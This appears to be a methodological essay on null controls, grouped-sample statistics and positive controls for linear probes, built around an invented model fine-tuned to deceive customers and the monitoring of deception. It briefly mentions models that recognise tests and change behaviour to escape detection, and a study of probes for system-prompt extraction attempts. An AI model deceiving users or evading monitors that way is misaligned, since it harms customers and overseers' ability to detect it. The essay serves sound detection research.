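All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has fine-tuned a model to deceive customers in certain situations. The team writes 40 scenarios, 20 of which call for deception, and collects ten responses to each. The model deceives in every response to those 20 scenarios and in none of the others, so there are 200 deceptive responses and 200 honest ones. The team divides the 400 responses at random into five parts and tests a linear probe on each part after training it on the other four. The probe correctly classifies 92% of the responses as deceptive or honest.

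The team then runs four nulls:

- It shuffles the labels among the 400 responses.
- It picks 20 scenarios at random and labels all their responses "deceptive".
- It trains a text-only classifier on the responses, without any activations.
- It has a clean model, fine-tuned only on honest answers to customers, read the same 400 responses, and trains a new probe on that model's activations.

| Accuracy (%, invented) | Responses split at random | Whole scenarios held out |
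|---|---|---|
| Probe with the real labels | 92 | 71 |
| Labels shuffled among responses (average) | 50 | 50 |
| One random label per scenario (average) | 91 | 50 |
| Text-only classifier | 89 | 66 |
| Probe on the clean model | 91 | 69 |

With the random split, none of 999 shuffles among responses scores above 58%, so the probe passes this null with *p* = 0.001. When each scenario gets one random label, 95% of the scores lie between 87% and 95%, and 308 of 999 reach 92%, so the probe fails this null with *p* = 0.31.

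The team can conclude that the 92% is not luck, but it is not evidence that the probe detects deception, since a probe that only recognised the 40 scenarios would do just as well. The team can't conclude that the real probe works by recognising scenarios, or that the activations lack information about deception.

Passing the first null is easy to overinterpret. The invented probe would pass it even if it had learned only which scenarios were deceptive. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained probes to detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its shuffled-label probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52, which it takes as confirmation that the real probes had not memorised specific samples. The paper's tests on held-out content and held-out attacks are better evidence.

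The invented pattern has a close parallel in medicine. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) examined classifiers that diagnose Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings. They had many recordings from each of 22 people, split at random between training and test sets. To build the null, they gave each person a random diagnosis and applied it to all of that person's recordings. For voice recordings, the AUROCs under random diagnoses centred on 0.95, and the score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognising people. For a finger-tapping task, the real score was in the upper tail of the null, so that classifier had learned something about the disease as well.

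A more direct check is to train the evaluator to identify the group. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with a classifier, which identified the individual children from their movements with perfect accuracy. The team with the deception probe could likewise train a probe to identify the scenario.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend keeping all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split. The right-hand column of the table shows the results when scenarios are kept whole in the same way, with eight in each test part. The probe's accuracy falls to 71%. With random scenario labels, the average is now 50%, and only one of 999 scores reaches 71% (*p* = 0.002), so something the probe learned carries over to new scenarios. But the text-only classifier and the probe on the clean model do nearly as well, so the team has little reason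 to think the probe detects anything specific to the deceptive model.

A positive control shows whether the test could have found such a signal. The team could add a fixed vector to the activations from 20 of the 40 scenarios, chosen at random, then train a probe on some of the scenarios and test whether it detects the vector in the rest. If the probe succeeded only with a very large vector, 40 scenarios would be too few to find a modest signal.

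### Why 400 responses count as about 60

Ten responses to one scenario, like ten paraphrases of one statement, provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect,

DEFF = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of responses per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results for two responses to the same scenario. Dividing the number of responses by DEFF gives the effective sample size.

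If ρ is 0.6, DEFF is 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.4, and the 400 responses are equivalent to about 62 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 40. The effective sample size is closer to 40 than to 400 whenever ρ is above about 0.09.

Treating the responses as independent gives the probe's 71% a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from 67% to 75%. The correction raises the standard error to 5.7 points and widens the interval to between 60% and 82%. Collecting 100 responses per scenario instead of ten would raise the effective sample only from 62 to 66, so the team needs more scenarios.

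Such corrections can be large on real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Miller's formula estimates the effect of grouping from the scores, so the team does not have to guess ρ. But *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such estimates tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups, and the team has 40. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the usual intervals for small, grouped datasets and proposes a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

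Miller also recommends comparing two systems question by question, because both tend to get the same questions wrong. For the deception probe, the team should subtract the text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's within each scenario and average the 40 differences. If the average is 5 points with a standard error of 6, the 95% interval runs from −7 to +17 points, so the activations may add a great deal or nothing.

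### A study that combined several controls

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong et al., 2026) combines several of these precautions in a study of how language models assign responsibility and blame. In one of its stories, a general orders a strike on an abandoned building without knowing that workers are inside, while the platoon leader and the soldier who carry out the order do know. The model has to judge how responsible or blameworthy each person is. Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to detect five factors that psychologists consider important in such judgments, including whether the person acted intentionally, foresaw the harm or had a duty to prevent it.

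The constructed stories fall into eight types, such as traffic accidents and food allergies. Yu and colleagues always tested a probe on a type that was absent from its training data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising scenarios. They trained separate probes for English and Chinese, because a translation of a test story in the training data would have revealed the answer. For stories based on real online posts, they used ordinary random splits. Accuracy for intention and duty approached 90% in the larger models, compared with 50% by chance.

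One of three controls used probes trained on shuffled labels. These probes stayed near chance in all five models, which rules out luck and scoring errors.

The second control compressed each activation vector to 64 random mixtures of its components. The real probes generally did better, but the compressed vectors still contain information from the model, as Yu and colleagues point out. The control therefore shows how much the probe loses through compression, but it doesn't show what the probe would score if the property were absent.

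The third control was a classifier that used only three- to five-character strings from the story. The probes beat it in most layers of the three larger models. This control is the most important of the three because it tests whether the wording of the stories is enough to predict the labels.

This control is weaker than it could be because the classifier received the story without the question. Its input was the same for the general, the platoon leader and the soldier, but only the general was unaware of the workers, so it could classify at most two of the three correctly. The probe used activations from a prompt that named the person, which may explain some of its advantage over the classifier. A fairer control would give the classifier the question too.

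The classifier also lacked the reasoning that the model wrote before answering, which might have stated outright that someone acted on purpose. Yu and colleagues partly address this with probes trained at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Average accuracy there was slightly higher (73.8% against 71.1%).

### How nulls fail

Random labels can be harder to learn than real ones. If all the deceptive scenarios in the invented example were about sales and all the honest ones about cooking, the probe could learn the real labels from topic alone, but it would have to memorise 40 separate labels if they were assigned to scenarios at random. The real probe would then beat the null score even though it had only learned to tell sales from cooking. Writing a deceptive and an honest version of each scenario prevents this.

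Matched pairs need to stay together when the data is divided into training and test sets, because splitting them at random can push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that a probe on a language model had 24.4% accuracy when one member of a pair was in the training data and its near-copy with the opposite label was in the test data. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy to 56%. A null with split pairs would also fall below 50% and be too easy to beat.

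A null may also retain the property it is supposed to remove. The text-only classifier has no access to the model, but it reads the deceptive statements and, if it is good enough, might detect that they are false. If the probe only matched that classifier's score, this would count against the claim that activations add something, but not against the probe as a lie detector. The clean model may likewise detect a falsehood in text that another model wrote. Random networks have a similar weakness, so researchers also use versions that randomise only part of the network. Braun recommends testing the whole procedure on data where the answer is certain. For contamination, this means splitting the clean reference questions into two random halves and treating one half as suspect. Over 20 such runs, the *p*-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

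Tuning can favour the real task if the null reuses the real probe's best settings without a search of its own. The text-only classifier also needs a comparable search, or it will be a weak baseline.

A null built from too few draws can make a result look stronger or weaker than it is. In the invented example, with whole scenarios held out, about 95% of the random labellings score between 38% and 62%. A team that tried only one labelling might get 40% and overrate its probe's 71%, or get 60% and dismiss it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that extra draws often take little compute, because several kinds of null need at most one more pass through the model.

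The invented team could also publish only the result of the first null, *p* = 0.001, without saying anything false. Statistical corrections do not solve the problem of selective reporting, but they help when a team would count beating any one of several nulls as success. With four independent nulls and a threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false win is about 19%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for every comparison in an analysis, including those a user might prefer not to report. If the claim requires the probe to beat all four nulls, no correction is needed, because the probe is unlikely to beat all four if even one rival explanation is true.

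Two scores can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. In the example, the text-only classifier is not significantly worse than the probe, but with an interval from −7 to +17, the probe could still have a large advantage. To show that two scores are practically the same, a team must choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. *Confound-leakage* and Kaplan both take this approach, and Kaplan also reports how large a change the test could have missed. With a margin of 5 points, the invented team would need about 490 scenarios to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the true difference were zero.

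### Questions that need another kind of experiment

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Yu and colleagues added or subtracted each probe's direction just before the model gave its judgment. If the model uses its representation of intention, it should assign more blame when that representation is strengthened and less when it is weakened. As a comparison, they made changes of the same size in the same place, using random directions and directions from probes trained on shuffled labels.

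Sixty percent of the way through the network, 33 of 50 combinations of model, factor and task passed all three comparisons (two with these controls and one with the unaltered model). At 20%, only six passed. Intention and duty passed in all five models at both 60% and 80%. This is good evidence that those directions can influence the judgment, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them, because pushing activations along a direction may also affect other features. The *p*-values are also too low, because the calculation assumes that several questions about the same story are independent. However, the test is strict in requiring more than half of the questions to shift as predicted, so a direction that reliably changed 40% of the judgments would have failed.

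These nulls also cannot rule out that a probe detects something that merely accompanies the property in the model's activations. To test for this, researchers need data in which one occurs without the other. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such data to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe for a Llama model got all three parts of the classification right 94.0% of the time, 8 points more than the best text-only classifier. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the best text-only classifier's to 38.6%. The probe therefore used more than surface wording, although its large drop suggests that it also relied partly on wording. For the deception probe, the equivalent would be scenarios in which the model has a reason to deceive but tells the truth, and others in which it deceives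 without the usual reason.

The result may not hold in deployment if conditions that the null leaves unchanged are different there. In Kaplan's experiment, when a Qwen model reasoned before answering, training data that was up to three-quarters harmful had no detectable effect on its answers compared with training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models' answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. An operator might disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing both ways. Kaplan also found that answers to questions that looked like tests drifted no less than answers to other questions, but a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour could still escape detection.

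The most direct test of a deception monitor is to run it on real traffic without acting on its alarms, and have people check both the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. Checking the flagged conversations shows how many alarms are false. Missed cases are much harder to count. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one on average, so the team would also have to plant known cases of deception in the traffic and count how many the monitor catches.
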